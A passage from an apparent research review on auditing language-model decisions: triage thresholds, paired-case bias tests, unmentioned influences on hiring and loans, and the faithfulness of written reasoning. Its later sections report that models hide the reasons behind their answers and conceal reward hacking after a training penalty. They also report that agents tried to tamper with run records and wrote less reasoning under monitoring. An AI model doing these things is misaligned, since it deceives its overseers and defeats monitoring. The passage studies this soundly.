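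expected change from noise = √(2/π) × √(variance of a report made with a decision + one fifth of the variance of a report made alone)

The one-fifth comes from comparing each report with an average of five earlier ones. If both kinds of report have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, noise alone produces an average change of nearly 9 points. A researcher who overlooked this could mistake noise for a belief distorted by the stakes.

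They then trained each model to keep its original probability and take the action with the lowest expected cost. The models' choices became much more coherent, including on subjects and wordings that were not in the training. This is useful for people who want a reliable assistant, but it complicates later tests. Because the training target was the model's own earlier estimate, not the true outcome, a model can learn to make its probability and action agree without getting better at judging who will drop out.

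### Emergency triage

Yamin and colleagues tried to separate errors of probability from errors of priority in emergency triage, using the fictional patients on whom ChatGPT Health had done badly. Their main analysis covers 576 case variants, including 64 clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48 percent of the emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily.

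The researchers asked 18 configurations of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. When one emergency and one non-emergency were picked at random, each configuration gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-5-mini, their stand-in for ChatGPT Health, missed emergencies largely because of how it weighed them against unnecessary visits. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent.

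The paper partly acknowledges a problem with this conclusion. If a model only lowers its threshold, it will catch more emergencies but will normally send more healthy patients to hospital too. Here, the improvement came without any increase in unnecessary referrals. Even at the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. A different cost ratio can't explain either result. At least part of the failure seems to be that the decisions did not use all the information in the probabilities, which is a failure of sufficiency. The product's unknown instructions and safeguards may also have contributed.

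The 18 configurations had very different default priorities, ranging from moderate to strong concern about missed emergencies. This was measured by a fitted ratio of how heavily each one weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. For most configurations and prompts, a single threshold on the stated probability reproduced between 80 and 100 percent of the decisions. But the fitted ratio depends on the model's own stated probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers everyone it rates above 9 percent, but rates patients with a true risk of 30 percent at only 5 percent. It would send those patients home even though its fitted ratio is a cautious ten to one.

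Stated costs worked better here than in the earlier diagnosis study, at least for the more capable models. The researchers tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed them closely over most of the range, and so did GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly moved without reasoning. The Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme. The prompt told the models to minimise expected cost, so these results measure how well they carry out an explicit calculation. They don't tell us whether a model weighs errors in this way when nobody asks it to. (Researchers have also looked for the causes of triage errors inside a model.)

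### From test cases to patients

These studies use simplified cases, and some of the simplifications directly affect the results. The heart task uses patients chosen so that their true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas most clinic patients may be at low risk. A model's agreement with its fitted costs could be much higher or lower for those patients. Some heart descriptions also include findings that nearly settle the diagnosis, such as a moderately narrowed aortic valve. The fever task asks for the probability that a child's temperature is above a threshold, but a nurse would measure the temperature with a thermometer.

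The triage cases are more realistic, but there are fewer distinct ones than the totals suggest. Ramaswamy's team wrote each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, sex and other details. If every case appeared in all 16, the 64 emergencies come from only four clinical situations. The main analysis also leaves out 384 variants in which doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure that it had to be in an emergency department. Models are most likely to need good judgment in these uncertain cases. When the researchers counted them as emergencies and added textbook cases, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly fell to between 86 and 94 percent.

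In a real consultation, a model also has choices that these tests exclude. It can ask another question, order a diagnostic test or suggest that the patient call back tomorrow. The downside of deferring then depends on what happens next, such as how long the patient waits and whether a doctor is free, so a single number D can't represent it.

The method may transfer better than the numbers. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could review a modest sample of its own cases, decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit, and find the threshold on the model's stated probability that minimises the total harm from both errors. A computer could then apply the threshold without asking the model for a decision. This would work even if the stated probability were not a real belief or were poorly calibrated, as long as the model kept ranking patients well. The hospital would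 have to repeat the exercise whenever the model or the mix of patients changed.

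## Tests that change one fact in a case

The probability a model gives for a patient does not show which facts in the notes produced it. Researchers can look for those facts with a paired-case test, in which they write two versions of a case that differ in one fact, give each to the model in a separate conversation, and compare the decisions. If changing the fact shifts decisions in a consistent direction over many cases, the fact influences them.

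The method comes from research on employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with matched fictitious applications. They gave some applicants names common among White Americans and others names common among Black Americans, then compared how often employers called back. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), the design supports causal conclusions because every job-relevant fact stays the same. The method suits models even better than employers, because employers might notice if the same application arrived twice under different names.

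### Counting flips

Suppose a model decides 200 loan applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's religion:

| | Approved in version B | Rejected in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in version A | 120 | 18 |
| Rejected in version A | 6 | 56 |

The model approves 138 applications in version A and 126 in version B, a difference of 6 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard way to check whether such a difference could be chance, uses only the 24 pairs in which the decision flipped. If religion had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twenty-four tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6 only about 2.3 percent of the time. For larger samples, researchers usually calculate

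(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. If the fact has no effect, this figure exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. Here it is 6.

The other 176 pairs affect the size of the effect but not the result of the test. The same 24 flips among 2,000 applications would be just as unlikely to arise by chance, but the difference in approvals would be only 0.6 percentage points.

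A researcher who tests many facts needs a stricter threshold. With a 5 percent threshold, testing 100 irrelevant facts would produce about five false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 percent for 100 facts. With 24 flips, a split of 18 to 6 would then fail, and the split would have to be at least 21 to 3.

### Decisions that flip by themselves

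Models sometimes change their answers even when nothing in the case changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 fictional cases, and its action differed in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending patients to intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution about controlled drugs, for which the agent had no stated criteria. Some audits report only how often decisions flip when a fact is changed, and *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts any change in the output as a violation of fairness. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) cites flip rates of 5.4 to 13 percent among 18 models that assessed call-centre conversations. Those figures are hard to interpret without identical reruns for comparison, because some of the decisions might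 have flipped anyway.

For a yes-or-no action, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a real effect adds surprisingly little to the flip rate:

flip rate = average flip rate between identical reruns + (difference in the probability of the action)²

If a model approves version A 50 percent of the time and version B 60 percent of the time, rerunning the same version changes the decision 49 percent of the time on average. Switching versions raises this only to 50 percent. The direction of the changes is much more informative, because the model approves only B in 30 percent of pairs and only A in 20 percent. McNemar's test detects this imbalance.

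In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two current models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 CVs, then shortlisted the top five for each job. Rerunning identical CVs replaced about 30 percent of Luna's shortlist and 18 percent of Sol's. Adding a name, or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin, removed 25 to 50 percent of Luna's shortlisted candidates and 4 to 15 percent of Sol's. Neither model's scores shifted significantly between groups, but Ul Haq and colleagues warn that the instability could hide a bias. They could detect differences of a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale with JEV, a much steadier program that chooses among fixed answers without writing text.

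Even a consistent shift may come from editing the text rather than from the fact that was changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares edits of one fact with paraphrases that change a similar share of the text. On one set of medical cases, only 5 of 120 tests found a significantly larger effect for the targeted edits, and no test did on a set of decisions about people of different demographic groups. This comparison may be too strict if the paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, but it shows how easily researchers can mistake general sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to a particular fact.

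### Searching for influences that models do not mention

Most audits test facts that researchers already suspect, such as race or gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others, looking for facts that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared as reasons in its written reasoning. They tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview 1,336 job candidates, approve 2,500 synthetic loan applications and admit 1,500 synthetic university applicants.

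For each task, the researchers grouped similar applications and gave 30 varied examples to another language model, OpenAI's o3, to generate factors that might sway a biased reader. They did not give o3 the tested models' decisions. Across the three tasks, o3 generated 647 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates, used a language model to write paired versions of applications for each remaining factor, and used another to check whether the pairs differed in anything else relevant. This left 321 factors.

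They then dropped any factor that a model cited as a reason in more than 30 percent of its ordinary responses. They ran paired tests on the rest, using growing numbers of applications and a Bonferroni correction, and stopped early when the evidence was strong or a significant result had become very unlikely. They also applied the 30 percent limit to the responses in flipped pairs. A model counted as citing a fact if it called the fact irrelevant, but not if it only repeated it.

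The search produced 52 findings, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These are the factors that influenced decisions without exceeding the limit:

| Change that raised acceptance | Task | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity instead of majority | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
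| | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion instead of majority | Loans | 1 | 3.7 |
| Better English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| More formal tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Spanish fluency | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |

The 52 findings overlap because the search often tested one attribute in several ways. For example, it signalled gender by changing pronouns or first names, or by adding the word "male" to a job title.

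The table leaves out the largest influences because the models discussed them. In one hiring test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited it in every pair where its decision changed. In another, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the models cited it in their reasoning 79 percent of the time.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of loan applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion appeared as a reason in 12.4 percent of the responses in pairs where the two decisions differed. In one pair, the applicant's debts were identical, but the model's reasoning described them as too serious to overlook in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

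This is strong evidence that religion influenced the model's choices on average, since chance would produce an imbalance this large about once in a million tests. The published figures imply that very roughly 220 flips favoured the minority religion and 130 favoured the majority one. The model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so many flips in both directions may have been random. The pair about debts therefore illustrates the pattern but can't establish that religion caused that particular flip.

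Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to secretly favour certain applicants. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and identified the direction of each correctly. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the search correctly excluded all 40 cases. But the search can test only factors that the researchers or o3 propose, so it would miss a bias based on applicants' postcodes if neither proposed testing them.

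### Edits that change more than intended

Some facts are hard to change without changing others. When the rewriting model shortened CVs to test the effect of length, it also removed achievements. When it replaced an elite university with a community college, it often changed a four-year degree to a two-year one. The checking model rejected 42 percent of the factors for such problems. In a sample, 80 percent of its ratings were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale.

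Some doubtful edits seem to have passed the checks. In the published excerpts from one test of tone, the applicant who writes casually wants a loan to relax and have a great time, while the one who writes formally wants a holiday that will let the whole family recharge. A lender might respond to the mention of family instead of the tone. The measured effect also depends on the exact edits. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated three new sets of CVs for Gemma 3 12B, the effect of Spanish fluency was 2.6 points in one set, 1.4 in another and 0.7 in the third.

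Spanish fluency is also ambiguous, because a model might respond to the skill itself or to an ethnic group it associates with the language. The researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models. In the first 200 pairs, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that the models were not simply responding to a second language. But no effect passed the full statistical test, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only model in which the original search had found the influence.

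Changing one fact can also make a case unrealistic. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that if researchers change only a sensitive attribute, features that depend on it keep their old values. Changing "Neil" to "Neila" on a CV does not change the career the CV describes. The test therefore measures the effect of the name when the rest of the CV stays the same, not the whole difference in how a model treats the men and women who actually apply.

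### Stated principles and immigration choices

Researchers can also vary many facts at once and separate their effects statistically. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of fictional immigrants and told the models to choose one from each pair to admit to the United States. The profiles varied nine facts at random, including gender, education, country of origin and job plans. Mao and Zhao then fitted a formula in which each fact adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of being chosen, much like the one Freedman and Toni used for drugs and policies.

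They also interviewed the models, and GPT-3.5 replied that "gender should not influence immigration decisions". But the fitted formula predicts that, if a man and a woman were otherwise identical, GPT-3.5 would choose the woman about 58 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 63 percent. The gaps between the woman and the man are 16.8 and 25.5 percentage points. The same formula fitted to people's choices predicts that they would choose the woman about 53 percent of the time.

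For nationality, the mismatch was sometimes reversed, with statements suggesting a bias that the choices didn't show. In the interviews, the models rated Germany and France above Poland, and GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. But in GPT-4's choices, Polish applicants did at least as well as German and French ones, and Iraqi applicants did slightly better than all three groups.

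As with the stated costs of diagnostic errors, GPT-3.5 gave a principle and not a prediction of its own choices. It also had no way to call a pair of applicants a tie. (Other experiments test stated reasons more directly, for example by planting a hint in a question.)

### Triage as evidence arrives

In a variant of the method, researchers remove or move whole passages instead of changing one fact. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* to study which parts of a conversation affect emergency triage. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read 425 simulated conversations between nurses and patients. They rated each patient's urgency from 1 to 5 after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and at four later points.

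The researchers scored the ratings with a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 for chance agreement. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete hospital records. They scored lower at every stage when given conversations, and adding more of the conversation led to little or no improvement. Deleting the first four turns changed the first score by 0.02 to 0.21, and the change persisted at later stages. Deleting later passages had almost no effect.

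Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint. The complaint's content seems to matter more than its early position, because moving it to the end of the conversation restored the final score. Order still has some effect, since shuffling the turns changed every model's scores. The evidence about later passages is also indirect, because deleting them could change many individual ratings without changing overall accuracy if the improvements and errors cancelled out. Counting the ratings that changed would show whether this happened.

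The models could identify warning signs in the later turns but didn't use them well. In the four open-weight models, the probability of the correct rating fell by a factor of about two to six between the first stage and the last. When models and clinicians could choose when to decide on 50 conversations, the clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295.

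### When small averages matter

An effect of 3.7 percentage points means about 93 more approvals in 2,500 applications. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast their effects with the 50 percent gap in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, but that 50 percent is a relative difference. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5 percent of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The models' effects are therefore similar in absolute size, but smaller in relative terms because the models' acceptance rates are much higher than 10 percent.

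An average effect can also be concentrated in a small share of cases. If four in five loan applications are so strong or weak that religion can't change the outcome, an average effect of 3.7 points means an effect of 18.5 points on the rest. In the immigration formula, GPT-4's preference for women creates a gap of 25.5 points between otherwise identical applicants. But gender makes little difference when one applicant has a job contract and the other still has to look for work. A man with a contract is chosen over a woman without one about 98 percent of the time, and a woman with a contract is chosen over a man without one about 99 percent of the time.

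An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out, for example if a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single software engineering job, so they could not test for this.

They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline findings. But those tests are also more likely to keep factors whose effects happened to come out high in the sample, so the remaining estimates tend to be too high. A lender that relies on one of these findings should measure the effect again on new applications.

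### From an influence to its cause

A well-run paired-case test can show that changing one fact changes a model's decisions, on average, for cases and prompts like those tested. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias" and leave others to judge whether it is improper, which depends on the task. Good English may be relevant to a job but not to a loan. In triage, the official rules start from the patient's complaint, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it, but not to neglect later warning signs.

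The test also leaves open how the fact affects the decision inside the model. The sentence about religion might lower the model's estimate of the risk of default, or make it accept a higher risk. It might also raise the score of "approve" without involving any estimate of risk. All three could produce the same flips. Asking for the probability of default in both versions would help, since a stable probability would count against the first explanation, provided that the model's report reflects what it uses. (Researchers have also reduced similar biases by altering activations, which is more direct evidence about the internal route.)

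QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but their developer trained them differently afterwards. In loan decisions, each had three influences that it rarely mentioned. Both favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ favoured women and only Qwen2.5 favoured a formal tone. Later training may therefore change which facts sway a model without making it more likely to mention them. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected and produced the preferences for women and minorities. They have no direct evidence for this, and say a good test would compare a model before and after such training.

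## The reasons models give for their choices

A paired-case test may need hundreds of cases to reveal one influence on a model's decisions. Asking the model for its reasons takes one question, so reliable answers would save researchers most of the work of inferring reasons from choices. Earlier results give reason to doubt the answers. Models' diagnoses fitted poorly with how serious they said different medical errors were, and models favoured some loan and job applicants because of facts they rarely cited. Freedman and Toni asked about reasons more directly, by having each model choose between two drugs, policies or software packages and then name the attribute that had mattered most.

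### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Freedman and Toni compared these answers with the formula they had fitted to each model's earlier choices. In that formula, each attribute contributes its weight times the difference between the two options' ratings, with low, medium and high counting as −1, 0 and 1. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the formula predicts. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.3 for durability. Drug A is two levels safer than drug B and one level more durable, but one level less effective. Safety then contributes 2, durability 0.3 and efficacy −1.5, for a total of 0.8. If the constant is zero, the formula gives drug A a 69 percent chance of being chosen. The driver is safety, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

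The named attribute matched the driver only 61 percent of the time, but part of the mismatch comes from the formula, which mispredicts about a fifth of new choices. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver is an advantage of the option the model rejected, so a model that names an advantage of the option it chose can't match the driver. These errors could account for up to half of the mismatches. But some matches happen by chance, because an option often has only one or two advantages to name. If the ratings were evenly distributed, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver roughly half the time.

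Close decisions explain more of the disagreement. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0 percent of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions to the chosen option were most nearly equal, compared with 11.0 percent in the quarter where one attribute stood out most clearly. In a close case, unlike a clear one, a small error in the fitted weights can change which attribute is identified as the driver.

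Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the fitted formula and the model's stated reason pointed to different attributes, and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the formula's main attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2 percent of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0 percent. Rating both options "medium" on the attribute gave similar figures, 59.6 and 30.6 percent. Some of these choices would have flipped anyway, since answers often changed when the same problem was ordered differently. But this noise affects both attributes, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The fitted formula was therefore the better guide to what would change a decision.

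Written reasoning before the answer usually improved the match. The table gives the percentage of named attributes that matched the driver, without and then with reasoning:

| Model | Drugs | Policies | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5 → 72.2 | 80.4 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 77.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.1 → 60.3 | 55.4 → 75.0 | 36.8 → 55.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.2 → 63.3 | 70.3 → 78.9 | 59.4 → 64.7 |
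| Ministral-3-14B | 52.8 → 42.0 | 66.3 → 45.8 | 49.7 → 42.9 |

Ministral is the exception, but the formula also predicted its choices much less well in the reasoning version, at about 65 percent compared with 76 to 79 percent. The formula's account of what drove its choices is therefore less reliable, and the drop may be weak evidence about its reports.

Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. When they reordered or repeated a problem, the scores varied less than the direct answers did. But the top-scoring attribute matched the one driving the model's choices only 61.3 percent of the time, so a model can consistently give the same wrong reason.

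### Planted hints and contradictory answers

Freedman and Toni had to estimate what drove each choice, but an experimenter who plants the cause knows it in advance. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They checked that a model had used the hint, then looked for any mention of it in the written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that said the answer came from unauthorised access to a system, Claude's rate was 41 percent and R1's was 19 percent.

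The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also reveal more in it. The share of faithful reasoning rose at first, but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

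A further experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to do so in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. In Anthropic's illustration, a question asks what increases the risk of cancer and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish without mentioning the hint, so a reader would not learn why the answer changed.

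Models also rationalise answers when nobody has planted anything in the prompt to sway them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that these models already leaned towards yes or no and produced arguments to fit.

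Such contradictions reached 13 percent in one commercial model. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, although both models left most of Anthropic's hints out of their stated reasoning. A contradiction proves that something went wrong, but a model can rationalise a correct answer without contradicting itself. The hint test can catch a model leaving out what influenced it, but only for influences that researchers plant, and the hints are artificial.

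Cutting the reasoning short is another way to test whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked for its answer. If the clinic's model answers "refer" after the first of six sentences and after every later one, the last five probably did not produce the decision. The paper calls such reasoning post hoc but notes that it can still be faithful. A doctor who recognises a heart attack at once may give the true reasons afterwards. A model might also need every sentence to reach its answer and still leave out something that influenced it.

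### When a model needs its written reasoning

Anthropic acknowledged that its quiz questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. The structure of models gives a reason to expect the text to reveal more on harder tasks. While computing one token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text then serves as working memory, and someone who reads it sees part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

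A monitor is a program, often another language model, that checks a model's reasoning or records of its actions for misconduct. In experiments reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes cases where OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs. Their reasoning remained transparent, so it exposed conduct that altered records might have hidden.

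Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is too incomplete to explain a decision. If a coding agent writes that it will add special exceptions for the tested inputs, a monitor can raise an alarm from that sentence alone, even if the agent omits every other reason for its plan. A rejected loan applicant, however, needs to know which facts counted against them. If the applicant's religion made the difference, reasoning about debts and income would not tell them so. Good results for monitors therefore don't show that written reasoning explains ordinary decisions.

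### A training penalty that changed the words

Training can also break the link between what a model writes and what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

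During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If hacking itself also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

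Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the finding as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

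OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative. The two cases are compatible if the damage depends on how strongly and for how long training rewards particular wording.

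### What the newest models leave unwritten

Since Anthropic's hint tests, models have become much better at solving problems without writing anything down. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force them to write out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the change with mathematics problems, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

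Other researchers reached a similar estimate with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time without written reasoning. The figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

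Doctors can often decide on a referral, and loan officers on a routine application, in less than 40 minutes. Skill at mathematics may not carry over exactly to such judgments, but a model like Astra plausibly needs little or no written reasoning to make them. If so, the reasoning it does write could omit the deciding factor without changing the decision.

OpenAI has also measured whether models can follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. This ability matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for other reasons. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, March 2026) found that 13 models complied in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of attempts. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. By September,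 according to the trade news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 16.1 percent and its successor, Astra, had scored 60.9 percent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for someone monitoring a long, complex project, but less helpful for inspecting a quick decision about one patient.

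In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

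凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If the report is right, an auditor can't assume that a model writes the same kind of reasoning in a test as in normal use.

Models' reasoning seems to become less legible for several reasons. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues found that models that predicted text better before further training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to one such change, recurrent depth, which generally means passing information through the same layers several times before writing a token. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) mentions a similar report about a new technique and notes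 that OpenAI disputes it.

Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. In OpenAI's March study, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on one small open-weight model, whose control fell more than tenfold during training. The effect may therefore depend on what the training rewards. Pachocki and colleagues regard unwritten problem-solving and control over reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can decide silently or rewrite its reasoning may still explain itself openly most of the time.

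The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for reducing a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative about the output. However, reasoning that simply announced "I will reject this loan" would predict the output perfectly without giving a reason. Researchers would need a separate test, such as a planted hint, to find out whether the reasoning identifies what caused the output.

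### Training a model to describe its weights

Another approach is to train models to report accurately on their decisions. Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues tried this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. For each kind of choice, the correct option depended on randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light in a flat counted compared with quiet surroundings. The training examples showed the choices but didn't state the weights.

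The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights inferred from their choices, and so accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in those weights. Common sense cannot explain even this partial accuracy, because the weights were random. The models had learned the weights from examples of choices and could partly describe what they had learned.

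Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct descriptions of their weights for some kinds of choice and tested them on others. The correlation rose to about 0.75. The descriptions also improved for choices the models had not been specially trained to make, where any weights came from their ordinary development. This makes it less likely that the models had only memorised a list of weights.

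These results are more encouraging than Freedman and Toni's, but the comparison isn't exact. Plunkett and colleagues asked models for weights that applied to a whole class of choices, whereas Freedman and Toni asked what had mattered most in a particular case. A model could correctly report that it generally gives efficacy a lot of weight and still fail to report that safety decided its choice between these two drugs.

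To train a model this way, researchers must still know the weights, or estimate them from its choices, before they can reward or check its descriptions. A hospital might use such a model to get quick reports on many kinds of decision, but it would still need to compare a sample of those reports with the model's actual choices.

### Access or learned association

A model can accurately report how it decides without examining its decision process. Suppose that training on loan choices strengthens everything in the model connected with steady income. The model could then favour applicants with steady incomes and, separately, write "steady income" when someone asks what matters. The report would be true because the same training shaped both the choices and the words. But the model would not have based the report on its decision process, and later training might change the choices without changing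 the report, or the reverse.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that GPT-4o, after training on examples of risky economic choices, would describe itself as risk-seeking, although no example contained such a description. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied similar effects in open-weight models and found that the training often amounted to adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations, which pushed it towards a general concept such as risk. That push can produce both the risky choices and the word "risky" in a self-description. It is a less natural explanation for GPT-4o's reports of the weights it gives to different factors, because a single push could not encode different numbers for many kinds of choice, although many separate associations could.

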